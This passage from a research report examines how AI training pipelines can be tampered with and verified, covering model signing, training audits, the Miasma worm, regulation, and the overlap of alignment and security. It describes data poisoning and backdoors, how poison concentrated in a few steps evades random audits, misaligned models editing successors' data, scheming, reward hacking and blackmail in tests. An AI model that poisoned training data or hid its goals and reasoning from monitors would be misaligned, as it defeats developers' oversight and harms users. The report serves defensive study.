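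Banerjee and Aarne also recommend write-once storage, which lets people add files but not alter or delete them. They recommend keeping copies in several places and rehashing the data regularly. An insider could still add a new, poisoned version of a dataset, so the training program has to use the version listed in the signed manifest, not simply the latest one.

To check that nobody has weakened a filter, a developer can plant samples that the filter should catch. A filter that catches 99.9 percent of bad documents will usually catch all of 100 planted ones. If someone has swapped in one that catches only 90 percent, about ten will get through, and the developer has to remove them before training starts. This test detects general damage but not a narrow exception. If an engineer changed the filter to accept one kind of text about lighthouses, it would still catch every planted sample that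 didn't resemble that text.

After training, the developer signs the approved checkpoint and regularly compares its hash with that of the model in use. Compressing the weights for deployment changes the hash, so the compressed version needs its own signature. A hacked server could report the expected hash while running another model, so Banerjee and Aarne would prefer to do this check through protected hardware.

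An auditor could also rerun a random sample of past requests through the signed checkpoint on a separate machine and compare the model's internal numbers with those from the original run. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a model produces bit-for-bit identical results when the chip type, software, compression format and division of work among chips are the same. The number of requests processed together usually has to match too. Almost any change to the weights would alter some of the internal numbers even on ordinary requests, so the auditor wouldn't have to know a backdoor's trigger to detect the change.

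### Signing models in practice

The main standard for signing AI models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signed manifest that can cover weights, settings and datasets together. The signature is a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

Several publishers of downloadable models use model signing. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalog, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models, but its *Signature verification* still labels the feature experimental. Google built a prototype for its model-sharing site Kaggle that signs models automatically on upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) explains that the prototype ties each signature to the uploader's account so that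 an impostor can't pass off a model as Meta's.

These signatures protect customers against a swapped or damaged file, but they don't prove how the publisher trained the model. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes three levels of model signing. At the lowest level, a signature shows only that the files are intact. The next level links a model to the data and earlier models behind it, and the highest lets a company's software accept or reject a model automatically based on those records. NVIDIA's and IBM's signatures are at the lowest level.

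Records of training data are less advanced. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for listing software components, can also describe the data and earlier models used to build a new model. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that these descriptions lack cryptographic proof. An OMS manifest can include a dataset's hash, but the hash doesn't prove where the data came from or that the model was trained on it.

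The best-known standard for ordinary software is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which covers attestations, or signed statements about how a program was built. At Build Level 2, a hosted service builds the program and signs a record of the source code and build steps. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't affect another and the code being built can't reach the signing key. These levels matter for AI developers too, because training depends on a lot of ordinary software.

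### The Miasma worm

On June 1, 2026, a worm called Miasma appeared in 32 packages that Red Hat publishes on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Microsoft (2026) counted more than 90 infected versions. When someone installed one, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access tokens for code repositories and cloud services, then used them to infect more packages.

The attacker took over a GitHub account and used it to make unauthorized changes to Red Hat's code, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026). The infected packages then went out through the company's normal publishing system, so reports that they carried valid provenance attestations are correct. The attestations accurately named the repository and the build service, but provenance doesn't prove that a package is harmless. Microsoft found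 that the worm also forged provenance for the packages it infected later.

Tenable, a security company, goes further and says that the packages had valid attestations at SLSA Build Level 3. This is doubtful, because SLSA (2026), which maintains the standard, rejected the same claim about a May 11 attack by Miasma's predecessor. That attack infected 84 package files from the TanStack project and spread to other packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Its signatures were genuine, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Red Hat published its packages through the same kind of system, so the objection probably applies to them too.

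SLSA Level 3 would have blocked the May attack, in which malicious code entered through storage that several builds shared. It might not have stopped Miasma, the June attack, because the attacker changed the source code, and even a perfectly isolated build service would have built the infected version. Requiring a second person to approve each source code change would have been more useful. SLSA now has a separate Source Track, with requirements for recording whether such a review took place.

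Simple monitoring can also help. Both build runs that published infected packages in May ended with an error. SLSA points out that an alarm for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

By June 5, the attackers were adding files to code repositories, and AI coding tools ran those files automatically when a developer opened the project. GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories within 105 seconds, according to the security company NSFOCUS in *AI Security Incident Case*. The attackers got in with an account they had already misused on May 19. Either nobody had replaced its access token in the 17 days since, or the worm had stolen the new one.

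These accounts report stolen passwords and infected code, but no altered dataset or model. Still, attackers could use the same method against a training pipeline. If a worm infected a program that prepares training data, the program could add poisoned examples, and the company's own system would sign the result. An engineer's stolen token could also give an outsider an insider's write access.

### Why a training run is hard to verify

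A finished checkpoint has a fixed hash, but a model in training changes with every step. An auditor could check a step by repeating it with the same weights and data, but two honest attempts often give slightly different results. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits,

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101.

A training chip splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and different kinds of chip combine the parts in different orders, which can make their results differ slightly. An auditor who accepts these differences gives an attacker room to hide a small change.

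The records would also be enormous. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving some or all of the weights, settings, data and intermediate results at every step, but concede that this would probably create major storage problems. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model of the same name, which has 1.6 billion weights and trained for about 81,000 steps. At 12 bytes per weight, including the running averages needed for training, saving every step would take about 1.6 petabytes. The developers, at the company Gensyn, instead saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, which reduces the total to about 16 terabytes, and recorded a hash for every step.

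### Progress on auditable training

Donaghy and colleagues made every step of OPEN-1B's pretraining exactly repeatable. Their software always adds numbers in the same order and feeds in the data in the same sequence, whatever the hardware. Anyone can download a checkpoint, repeat a step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches the published hash. Repeating the whole run on one of the team's own chips would take about two and a half years at the speed they measured, so they want many volunteers to check different steps.

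The team reports a slowdown of about five times compared with standard training software, excluding the hashing that the actual run did at every step. With hashing, their figures imply a slowdown of 6.7 times. The model also performs worse than OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size, partly because the slow software left time for only a tenth as much training text.

Much of this slowdown comes from making different kinds of hardware produce identical results. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made training of its large commercial models repeatable with minimal loss of speed. DeepSeek did this to find bugs and did not offer outsiders a way to audit the training. A developer checking its own runs could repeat them on the same kind of chip, so a fivefold slowdown isn't inevitable.

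An auditor can also save work by repeating only some steps. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) adds a signed, append-only record to ordinary training. For each step, the record contains a fingerprint of the data and a compact summary of the weights before and after. The system repeats a random 1 percent of steps during the run. This slowed the training of a model with 2 billion weights by at most 19 percent.

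If the auditor repeats a share p of the steps and the trainer secretly added data in k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the audit has a 1 percent chance of checking each training step, it would catch 250 poisoned documents in 250 separate steps with 92 percent probability. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any meaningful amount of poison, but they spread it evenly through the training run. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with only four fully poisoned steps, and the audit would have a 4 percent chance of catching at least one of them. A trainer who knows how the audit works would therefore concentrate the poison in a few steps. The system also relies on a scrambled program running on the trainer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't reverse-engineer or imitate it.

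*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) considers a company that pays a provider to fine-tune a model. The provider must hand over sealed records before it learns which steps the auditor will repeat. If the auditor picks ten of 200 steps at random, it has a 5 percent chance of hitting a single bad step and a 41 percent chance of hitting at least one if ten are bad. The auditor can improve these odds by concentrating on steps where the model's error or weights changed unusually. Compared with random selection, this cut audit time by 49 to 67 percent when the provider had altered learning rates, but increased it by 38 percent when the provider had skipped steps, because skipped steps rarely looked unusual. The researchers decided how many steps to check using knowledge of the attacks that a real auditor wouldn't have.

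| System | Training it covers | Largest model tested (weights) | Slowdown of training | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN-1B | Pretraining | 1.6 billion | 5 to 7 times | Repeats any step exactly, on many kinds of hardware |
| Training Witnesses | Pretraining | 2 billion | At most 1.19 times | Checks a signed record of the run, with 1% of steps repeated |
| ReplayAudit | Outsourced fine-tuning | 7 billion for an audit with random checks | Not comparable | Repeats selected steps after the provider seals the records |

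Other methods would keep the training data private. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it followed a declared procedure without revealing the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies such proofs to fine-tuning. These proofs are still slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes up to a second per step for a model with only 10 million weights. *Atlas* (2025) relies on protected hardware to record how a model was made, but it does not yet cover training spread across many machines, which large models require.

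All of these methods check whether the training matched the records, so every step will pass even if the declared data contains poison. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this case, and Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove biases from a model. A verified run does prove that the auditors are looking at the right dataset.

### What the controls cost

Signing a finished dataset or checkpoint takes little compute, so there is little reason not to do it. Verifying a whole run takes much more. Olmo 3's 47 days of pretraining would become about eight months with a method that slows training fivefold, or 56 days with one that slows it by 19 percent, if either method worked at that size.

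Approval rules take staff time. Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of their recommendations would noticeably slow down research, and expect companies to resist them for that reason. When AI agents write much of the code, requiring human approval for every change would quickly create a queue, and people who have to approve hundreds of changes a day stop reading them.

A company could require strict approval only for data, code and models that will end up in a product, and let researchers experiment freely. This seems the best compromise, but it leaves experiments exposed to the kind of sabotage that ByteDance suffered. The company would also have to review experimental code before using it in a product.

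Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing filtering among teams that each know only their own part, so that no single insider learns how all the filters work. They concede that this slows work, may make the filters worse and gives great power to the few people who understand the whole system. Those people would also be a foreign state's main targets for recruitment.

Dividing knowledge this way can also undermine multi-party authorization. If only one engineer knows how the spam filter works, a colleague's signature on a change to it adds almost no protection. Each team therefore needs at least two people who know its filter well, even though this gives attackers more people to recruit.

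## What do laws, standards and company policies require?

Several laws and codes now cover tampering with AI training, but the binding rules in force in December 2026 contain little detail on how to prevent it.

| Instrument | What it requires on training integrity | Of whom | From when | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Measures against poisoned data and compromised pretrained components, "where appropriate" | Providers of high-risk AI systems | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | Yes |
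| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Checks of training data for signs of tampering | Signatories with the most advanced general-purpose models | July 2025 | No, but it offers a way to meet binding duties |
| California's SB 53 | A published account of how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes and manages risks from internal use | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | January 1, 2026 | Yes |
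| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Same revenue threshold | January 1, 2027 | Yes |
| UK code on AI cybersecurity | Baseline security that takes data poisoning into account | Organizations that build or run AI | January 2025 | No |
| Joint guidance on AI data security | Provenance records, hashes and signatures | Organizations that train or run AI | May 2025 | No |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Nothing; it defines attacks and describes defenses | Nobody | March 2025 | No |

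Probably none of the binding rules would apply to the company whose cooking assistant favors turnips, because suggesting recipes is not a high-risk use and the company hasn't trained a frontier model.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Of these laws, only Article 15 mentions poisoning. It applies to high-risk systems, meaning those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires their providers to take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" on the training data or on pretrained components. A company that built a hiring tool on a downloaded base model would therefore have to consider whether someone had planted a backdoor in that model.

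The article doesn't specify any test, record or level of protection. A European standard is supposed to supply these details, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* describes a draft that covers both kinds of poisoning.

The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system. The sentence on poisoning is not limited to third parties, so it could cover an employee who corrupts the data. The wording is harder to apply to a chief executive who secretly orders a change to the company's own model.

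Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027, for sensitive uses and August 2, 2028, for regulated products. Legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. Most systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

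### The EU code of practice

General-purpose models have separate rules. Providers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large cyberattacks or humans losing control of a model. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, a date the Omnibus left unchanged, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its global turnover or have a model withdrawn, but it prefers to start with technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

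Most of the providers concerned have signed the code of practice, a voluntary way to meet these duties. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign at all. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is mainly about theft. Its central security commitment covers risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". Tampering with training comes up in an appendix on insider threats, which directs signatories to reduce the risk of sabotage by "checking training data for indications of tampering". The chapter doesn't specify how much data to check or how.

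It is far more specific about the weights. Signatories must keep a registry of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the files to a stated strength and review access at least every six months. Some of these rules and the required background checks on people who could change the weights also make tampering harder. A signatory can substitute other measures if it explains how they achieve the same goals.

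The security commitment has two exemptions that make sense only for theft. It doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download, and it ends when a company publishes a model's weights. A thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one, but a backdoor in that model would still harm its users. As downloadable models improve, more closed models become exempt.

For each model, signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report describing the training method and data, the system prompt, and any use of the model to develop other models. xAI's reports should therefore include Grok's prompt, even though the company appears to have stopped updating its public repository. Companies update these reports after major changes or, for their most capable models, usually every six months. An edit that lasts a few hours, like the one to Grok in May 2025, could easily be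 made and reversed between two reports.

### California and New York

Some duties under SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million (ZwillGen). These companies must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (Mayer Brown, 2025). This wording gives tampering the same importance as theft and covers insiders as well as outsiders. But it applies only to weights, so a company could comply without describing how it protects its training data or preference labels.

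The framework must also explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must send the state an assessment of these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, the April 2026 guide that also lists ways a model could corrupt its successor, notes that companies must follow the plans they publish but that the law sets no minimum standard for those plans. A company that publishes a weak plan therefore only has to follow that plan.

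SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law's text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) counts unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights as such an incident. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, however, the modification must have led to death or injury, so a developer who found a backdoor before it hurt anyone would not have to report it under this clause.

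New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then rewrote it to resemble California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). For tampering, the main difference from California's law is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The same article notes that state laws like this one conflict with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law.

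The penalties are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in New York and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of revenue would be $15 million for a company with $500 million in revenue.

### Official guidance

Official guidance is more specific about training data, but it is voluntary. NIST's 2025 taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) gives developers and regulators a common vocabulary for poisoning and backdoors and reviews the known defenses, without setting requirements.

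In May 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on AI data security. They recommend tracking where data came from, checking it with hashes and signing approved changes. They also warn about attacks that Carlini and colleagues discovered, which use expired web addresses and copies of Wikipedia. A developer who followed this advice would have many of the controls needed to detect changes to stored data.

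The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025) gives data poisoning as one reason AI needs separate security rules. The government intended the code to become the basis of an international standard. Voluntary advice can gain force by becoming a standard, because customers and public buyers can write the standard into their contracts.

### Company frameworks

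Leading developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe the safeguards they intend to have in place as their models become more capable. SB 53 now requires a company to follow the framework it publishes.

The frameworks do recognize sabotage. Anthropic's includes a threshold for it, and OpenAI's calls for safeguards "robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misaligned models. Google DeepMind's framework describes possible safeguards for important internal uses in which a model might undermine human control, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* calls them "illustrative". None of these passages requires a specific integrity control, such as signed datasets or a second person's approval for changes to training data.

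Most of the concrete security targets have been about preventing theft. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 standard to make weights harder to steal, and Google DeepMind's 2025 framework graded security by how well it keeps weights from leaving the company. In its August 2025 framework, xAI aimed to stop motivated non-state attackers from stealing critical information about its models. After the May 2025 episode, xAI promised to prevent unreviewed changes to Grok's prompt, but the promise did not cover Grok's training data.

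### Four proposals from Banerjee and Aarne

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to do four things that they think companies won't do well enough alone.

The first is to test the defenses by attacking them. Intelligence agencies would try to break into companies' systems, and private security firms would try to poison models. These tests would follow the example of Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on US military networks and infrastructure. The team exposed serious weaknesses, which helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command. One or two AI companies would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. By the third year, participation could become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts or those the government classes as critical infrastructure.

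The second proposal is for NIST to write voluntary standards that protect models from tampering as well as theft. They would have three levels, borrowed from RAND's framework for protecting weights:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups, terrorists, disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | About 100, for a year | Up to $10 million |
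| 3 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000, for several years | Up to $1 billion |

An attacker's budget is a sensible measure of how hard it is to break into a data center, but a poorer guide to poisoning. Publishing 300 web pages to poison training data costs almost nothing, and a single employee may already have the access that a foreign state would spend millions to obtain. NIST would probably have to define the levels for poisoning by what the attacker can change.

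Third, the Department of Homeland Security would set up a center where AI developers, cloud companies and security agencies warn each other about attacks. The White House's AI Action Plan already calls for such a center, but for industries that use AI rather than companies that develop it. Developers have an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but the government isn't part of it. Banerjee and Aarne also want explicit protection from antitrust law, because existing exemptions may not cover competitors who tell each other about poisoned data.

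Finally, government research agencies would hire three program managers to fund work on detecting subverted models, securing the machines used for training, and getting useful work safely from models that might be compromised. The TrojAI program is a precedent for this proposal.

### Risk reports for internal use

Companies usually use their most capable models internally before releasing them. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. Outsiders can't test a model during that time, but the model may already have access to the code and data for its successor. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a single format for reports on this internal use that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU.

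A company would write a report when an internal system is riskier than anything it has released, for instance because the system is more capable or lacks the usual safety filters. In it, the company would argue that the system is safe enough to use and present the strongest arguments against that conclusion. The report would cover the means, motive and opportunity of both the model and the employees who use it. If new evidence undermined the argument, the company would have 14 days to update it. Otherwise it would report every three months.

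These reports could show a regulator that a model has permission to edit training data without human review, a level of detail that the public laws don't require companies to disclose. They would be less useful for catching small changes, because the guide doesn't require a new report for minor ones, such as an edited system prompt. That keeps the paperwork manageable, but the Grok episodes show that a short edit can change a model's behavior a lot.

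### Cost, secrecy and government access

The proposals would take companies time and money, and the most realistic tests would be the most expensive. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a test attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars in computing. They therefore recommend separate test systems, although they aren't sure these would be realistic enough. They also don't know how to test pretraining attacks, because the effect of the poison may fade in later training and the tester would have to run every training stage to find out. To make risk reports less work, the guide lets companies reuse recent evaluations and write short updates when little has changed.

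Banerjee and Aarne's plan would impose a regulatory burden on industry in its mandatory third year, although they say it imposes none. Their claim is true of the pilot. If federal agencies bought only from companies that met NIST's voluntary standards, companies would also have reason to treat those standards as compulsory.

Secrecy is harder to resolve because a detailed account of a company's defenses could help an attacker. SB 53 lets companies redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The guide recommends putting information on insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators. Banerjee and Aarne want the results of test attacks classified and anonymized lessons shared among the participating companies. These precautions are reasonable, but they leave customers unable to tell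 whether a developer passed the tests.

A government intelligence team that learns how to get into a company's training systems could later use that knowledge to plant a secret loyalty in a model. Running the poisoning exercises on test systems would limit what the team learns, but the break-in exercises would still target real systems. An independent body could oversee those exercises and check that the team gave up its access afterward.

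Risk reports have the opposite weakness, because regulators would depend on what the company chose to tell them. An executive who had ordered a secret change could also influence the report. Employees might then be the only people able to expose the change, so protecting whistleblowers matters as much as the format of the report. SB 53 includes some whistleblower protections. In the EU, the people who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter consider the existing protections inadequate and have asked the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for anonymous reports from employees.

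## Why does pipeline integrity count as both alignment work and security work?

Alignment research tries to give a model the dispositions its developers intend. Security work tries to keep attackers from stealing, changing or disabling a system. Tampering with training defeats both, and the argument for treating integrity as a joint requirement has five steps:

1. An aligned model has the dispositions its developers intended.
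2. Models get their dispositions from training.
3. Anyone who can alter the training can therefore alter the dispositions.
4. Tests of the finished model can miss an altered disposition.
5. Evidence that a model is aligned is therefore only as good as the evidence that nobody altered its training.

Step 4 is easy to overlook, but the argument fails without it. If tests could find every hidden disposition, it wouldn't matter who had touched the training data. Let t be the probability that someone tampered with a model's training, and m the probability that tests miss the tampering. If untampered models always pass, the probability that a model which passed is a tampered one is

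tm / (tm + 1 − t)

Suppose the probability of tampering is 2 percent before testing, and the tests miss 90 percent of tampering. Passing the tests then lowers the probability only to 1.8 percent. If better controls cut the initial probability to 0.2 percent, passing would lower it to 0.18 percent. If the tests instead missed only 1 percent of tampering, passing would lower the probability to 0.02 percent even without better controls. These numbers are invented, but tests do often miss backdoors whose triggers the testers don't know.

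Step 5 is slightly too strong. Ten thousand good answers are evidence of how the model will answer similar questions, however it was trained. The training history matters when a developer draws conclusions about untested situations.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, argues that earlier Claude models showed no sign of dangerous, coherent goals of their own, so a similar development process probably hasn't produced such goals in the new model. Anthropic concedes that data poisoning could break this pattern and that it can't definitively rule poisoning out. In its earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic expected backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

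*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines an extra training stage meant to give models good motivations. It reports that small amounts of conflicting data in later training can override those motivations, though most of the experiments used one simple setting and a single run per condition. The model would learn the same thing whether the conflicting data came from a careless colleague or an attacker.

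Security teams also have reason to protect integrity, because a team that protects only confidentiality could successfully guard weights that an attacker has already corrupted. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) describes the usual chain of events: an attacker compromises part of a system, the system then behaves abnormally, and people outside it get hurt. Security work covers the start of that chain and safety work covers the end.

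### Six ways training can go wrong

The table compares two kinds of protection. Integrity controls include access limits, approval rules, signatures and records of where data came from. Alignment testing means looking for unwanted tendencies in a model's behavior or internal activity.

| What goes wrong | Integrity controls | Alignment testing | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes poisoned web text | Help trace and remove it once someone finds it | Finds broad preferences, often misses rare triggers | Both, partly |
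| A labeler gives dishonest ratings | Show who rated what, so that others can check | Finds broad preferences, often misses rare triggers | Both, partly |
| An engineer plants a backdoor | Can block the change or reveal its author | Finds clumsy changes | Mainly integrity controls |
| A misaligned AI edits its successor's data | Limit what the AI can change | Can reveal the problem before the AI gets access | Both |
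| A developer rewards the wrong behavior by mistake | Help find the cause afterward | Finds faults that appear in ordinary use | Mainly alignment testing |
| The company's leaders order a harmful change | Leave a record, unless leaders override them | Finds the change only if testers look and can speak freely | Neither reliably |

Hashes and signatures don't expose poisoned web pages or dishonest labels, but records are still useful. A developer who discovers one dishonest label can look up who wrote it and remove that person's other labels.

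An engineer may know which tests the company runs and design a backdoor that stays inactive during them. Requiring a second person to approve the change is better protection here, provided that person understands it, because approval doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests.

A misaligned AI that works on its successor calls for both kinds of protection. Anthropic's update lists poisoning the training data of future models among its six main paths to harm, and separates the risk into two questions:

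P(harm) = P(the model tries) × P(it succeeds if it tries)

Evidence about alignment mainly helps show whether a model would try to tamper with the training pipeline, while monitoring and security affect whether it would succeed. Both protections can fail together, because Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data, write research code, monitor AI agents and assess the alignment of new models. If these models share a fault, they are more likely to make a harmful edit and less likely to catch it, so a person or an unrelated model should do at least one of the checks.

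Honest mistakes in rewards usually come from people who are authorized to set them. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked its training environments for ways to earn reward by cheating. It found and fixed numerous problems, but missed some and trained the model on them. A stricter approval rule might have caught a few more, since a second reader can notice an error, but the main remedy is to monitor what the model learns.

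An order from the company's leaders is the hardest case. Integrity controls at least force leaders who keep the order secret to involve other people or override a rule, but when the order is given openly, there is no violation to detect. Testers can show that the model treats users badly, but the leaders decide whether that counts as a fault. Only someone with power over the leaders, such as a board, a court or a regulator, can settle the matter.

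### Shared tools

Alignment researchers and security staff both need a trustworthy history of each model. Anthropic (2026) plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and concerning behavior by insiders, "both human and AI".

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) asks for similar records for a different reason. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals and hides them from its developers. A scheming model can escape detection at the end of training if it chooses its moments well and people can't follow its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint might still reveal the problem. Apollo therefore wants outside auditors to examine three kinds of evidence:

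- intermediate checkpoints, which auditors could question without seeing any training data
- the training data, environments and reward models
- a log of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded

The log matters because a developer might respond to every alarming line in a model's reasoning by training the model on reasoning that looks better. Each correction could be sensible, but after enough of them the model may have learned to hide its thoughts.

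Someone investigating a planted backdoor would want nearly the same material, and both kinds of investigation need security controls to show that the material is genuine.

Banerjee suggests a test that depends on integrity even more directly. If a developer could prove that its stored training data was exactly what the model learned from, it could run all that data through the finished model and watch for misbehavior. Poisoned documents often contain the trigger, so the test might expose both the backdoor and the words that activate it. The test would take a lot of computing power, and the developer might need to know what misbehavior to look for. It would also miss inductive backdoors, whose triggers need not appear in the data.

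Both fields also test their defenses by planting problems, such as adding known bad documents to test filters or deliberately training misaligned models to test auditors. An audit for hidden behavior works the same way whether the behavior arose by accident or from an attack, so the same exercise can prepare a team for either.

### Accidents and adversaries

The fields differ most in what they assume causes a failure. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a simple checksum, which reveals accidental damage to a message but not tampering by an attacker who also computes a new checksum.

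This difference affects how the fields measure success. According to Qi and colleagues, safety work usually tries to reduce the average harm over the inputs a system ordinarily receives, while security work tries to reduce the greatest harm an attacker can cause. Suppose a model has a fault that appears in one of every million ordinary conversations. An attacker who knows what causes the fault can produce it every time.

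A method that improves a model in one respect can make it worse in another. Qi and colleagues give the example of adversarial training, which can make a model harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary inputs. Openness also has drawbacks, because an explanation of how a model works helps attackers exploit faults as well as helping engineers find them.

The division between alignment and security is becoming less clear as alignment researchers study models that might resist oversight. Researchers in a field called AI control treat the model as a possible attacker. Banerjee and Aarne compare this approach to "zero trust" computer networks, which keep checking users even after they have logged in. AI control combines monitoring with limits on what a model can do, so that people can use the model without being certain its training was sound. These measures would help against a loyalty whether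 someone planted it or it arose by accident.

### Who argues for a joint view

Lin and colleagues define safety and security by intent, so they count misaligned goals as a safety problem and data poisoning as a security problem. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) likewise reports that experts agree that model poisoning belongs under security but disagree about how much "safety" covers.

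Separate definitions help assign work to people with the right skills, but a developer who discovers a strange behavior often doesn't know whether anyone intended it. Banerjee claims that Pliny the Liberator accidentally backdoored Grok 4 because xAI had trained it on posts from X that were full of Pliny's jailbreaks. Like the claim about DeepSeek R1, this needs better evidence. If it is true, the problem would count as safety under Lin and colleagues' definitions. It would count as security if someone had written the same posts to corrupt the model, but xAI would have to make the same repair either way.

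Lin and colleagues acknowledge that safety and security depend on each other and call for a unified approach to managing risk. Qi and colleagues put more weight on the danger of keeping the two fields separate. They note that a US National Science Foundation program on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on defending those systems against adversaries, while a separate program at the defense research agency DARPA funded such defenses. Qi and colleagues also searched Meta's report on its Llama 2 models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. Medical devices are a better example than word counts, which are a crude measure. US regulators already had a risk-management framework for device safety, yet in 2014 they had to issue separate guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity.

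Governments can also focus too narrowly on misuse and overlook failures that involve no attacker, such as a model malfunctioning in a power grid. In February 2025, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* compares a focus on misuse alone to worrying about an airplane's pilot while ignoring whether the airplane is safe.

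In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) add a third group, the specialists who protect organizations from their own staff. They say that these specialists mostly don't think about AI, and that AI experts mostly don't think about insiders. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and note that replacing "person" with "entity" makes the definition work for AI too.

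Developers also divide the work. Anthropic's safety roadmap has separate areas for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Its update on Mythos Preview treats checks of training data and environments mainly as evidence about alignment, and protection of the weights as part of monitoring and security. Separate teams are reasonable, but someone has to be responsible for the whole pipeline. Otherwise the alignment team may assume that the data is genuine, while the security team assumes that genuine data is harmless.

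### Objections

Critics can point out that models become misaligned without tampering. Anthropic believes that Claude models' tendency to blackmail in some agent tests came from pretraining and survived later training. Apollo found that the reinforcement learning used for commercial models makes them more inclined to seek reward. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that training for consistent answers reduced cheating in some deliberately flawed test models but increased sycophancy in others.

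The objection is correct, since even perfect integrity controls would preserve a bad training method. They would still help researchers find out what went wrong, because the researchers could trust the records of the data and settings used. The same paper warns that an attacker could deliberately use consistency training to entrench bad behavior, so ruling out an attack also makes an accident easier to diagnose. If accidents are much more common than attacks, though, a developer should spend more on preventing accidents.

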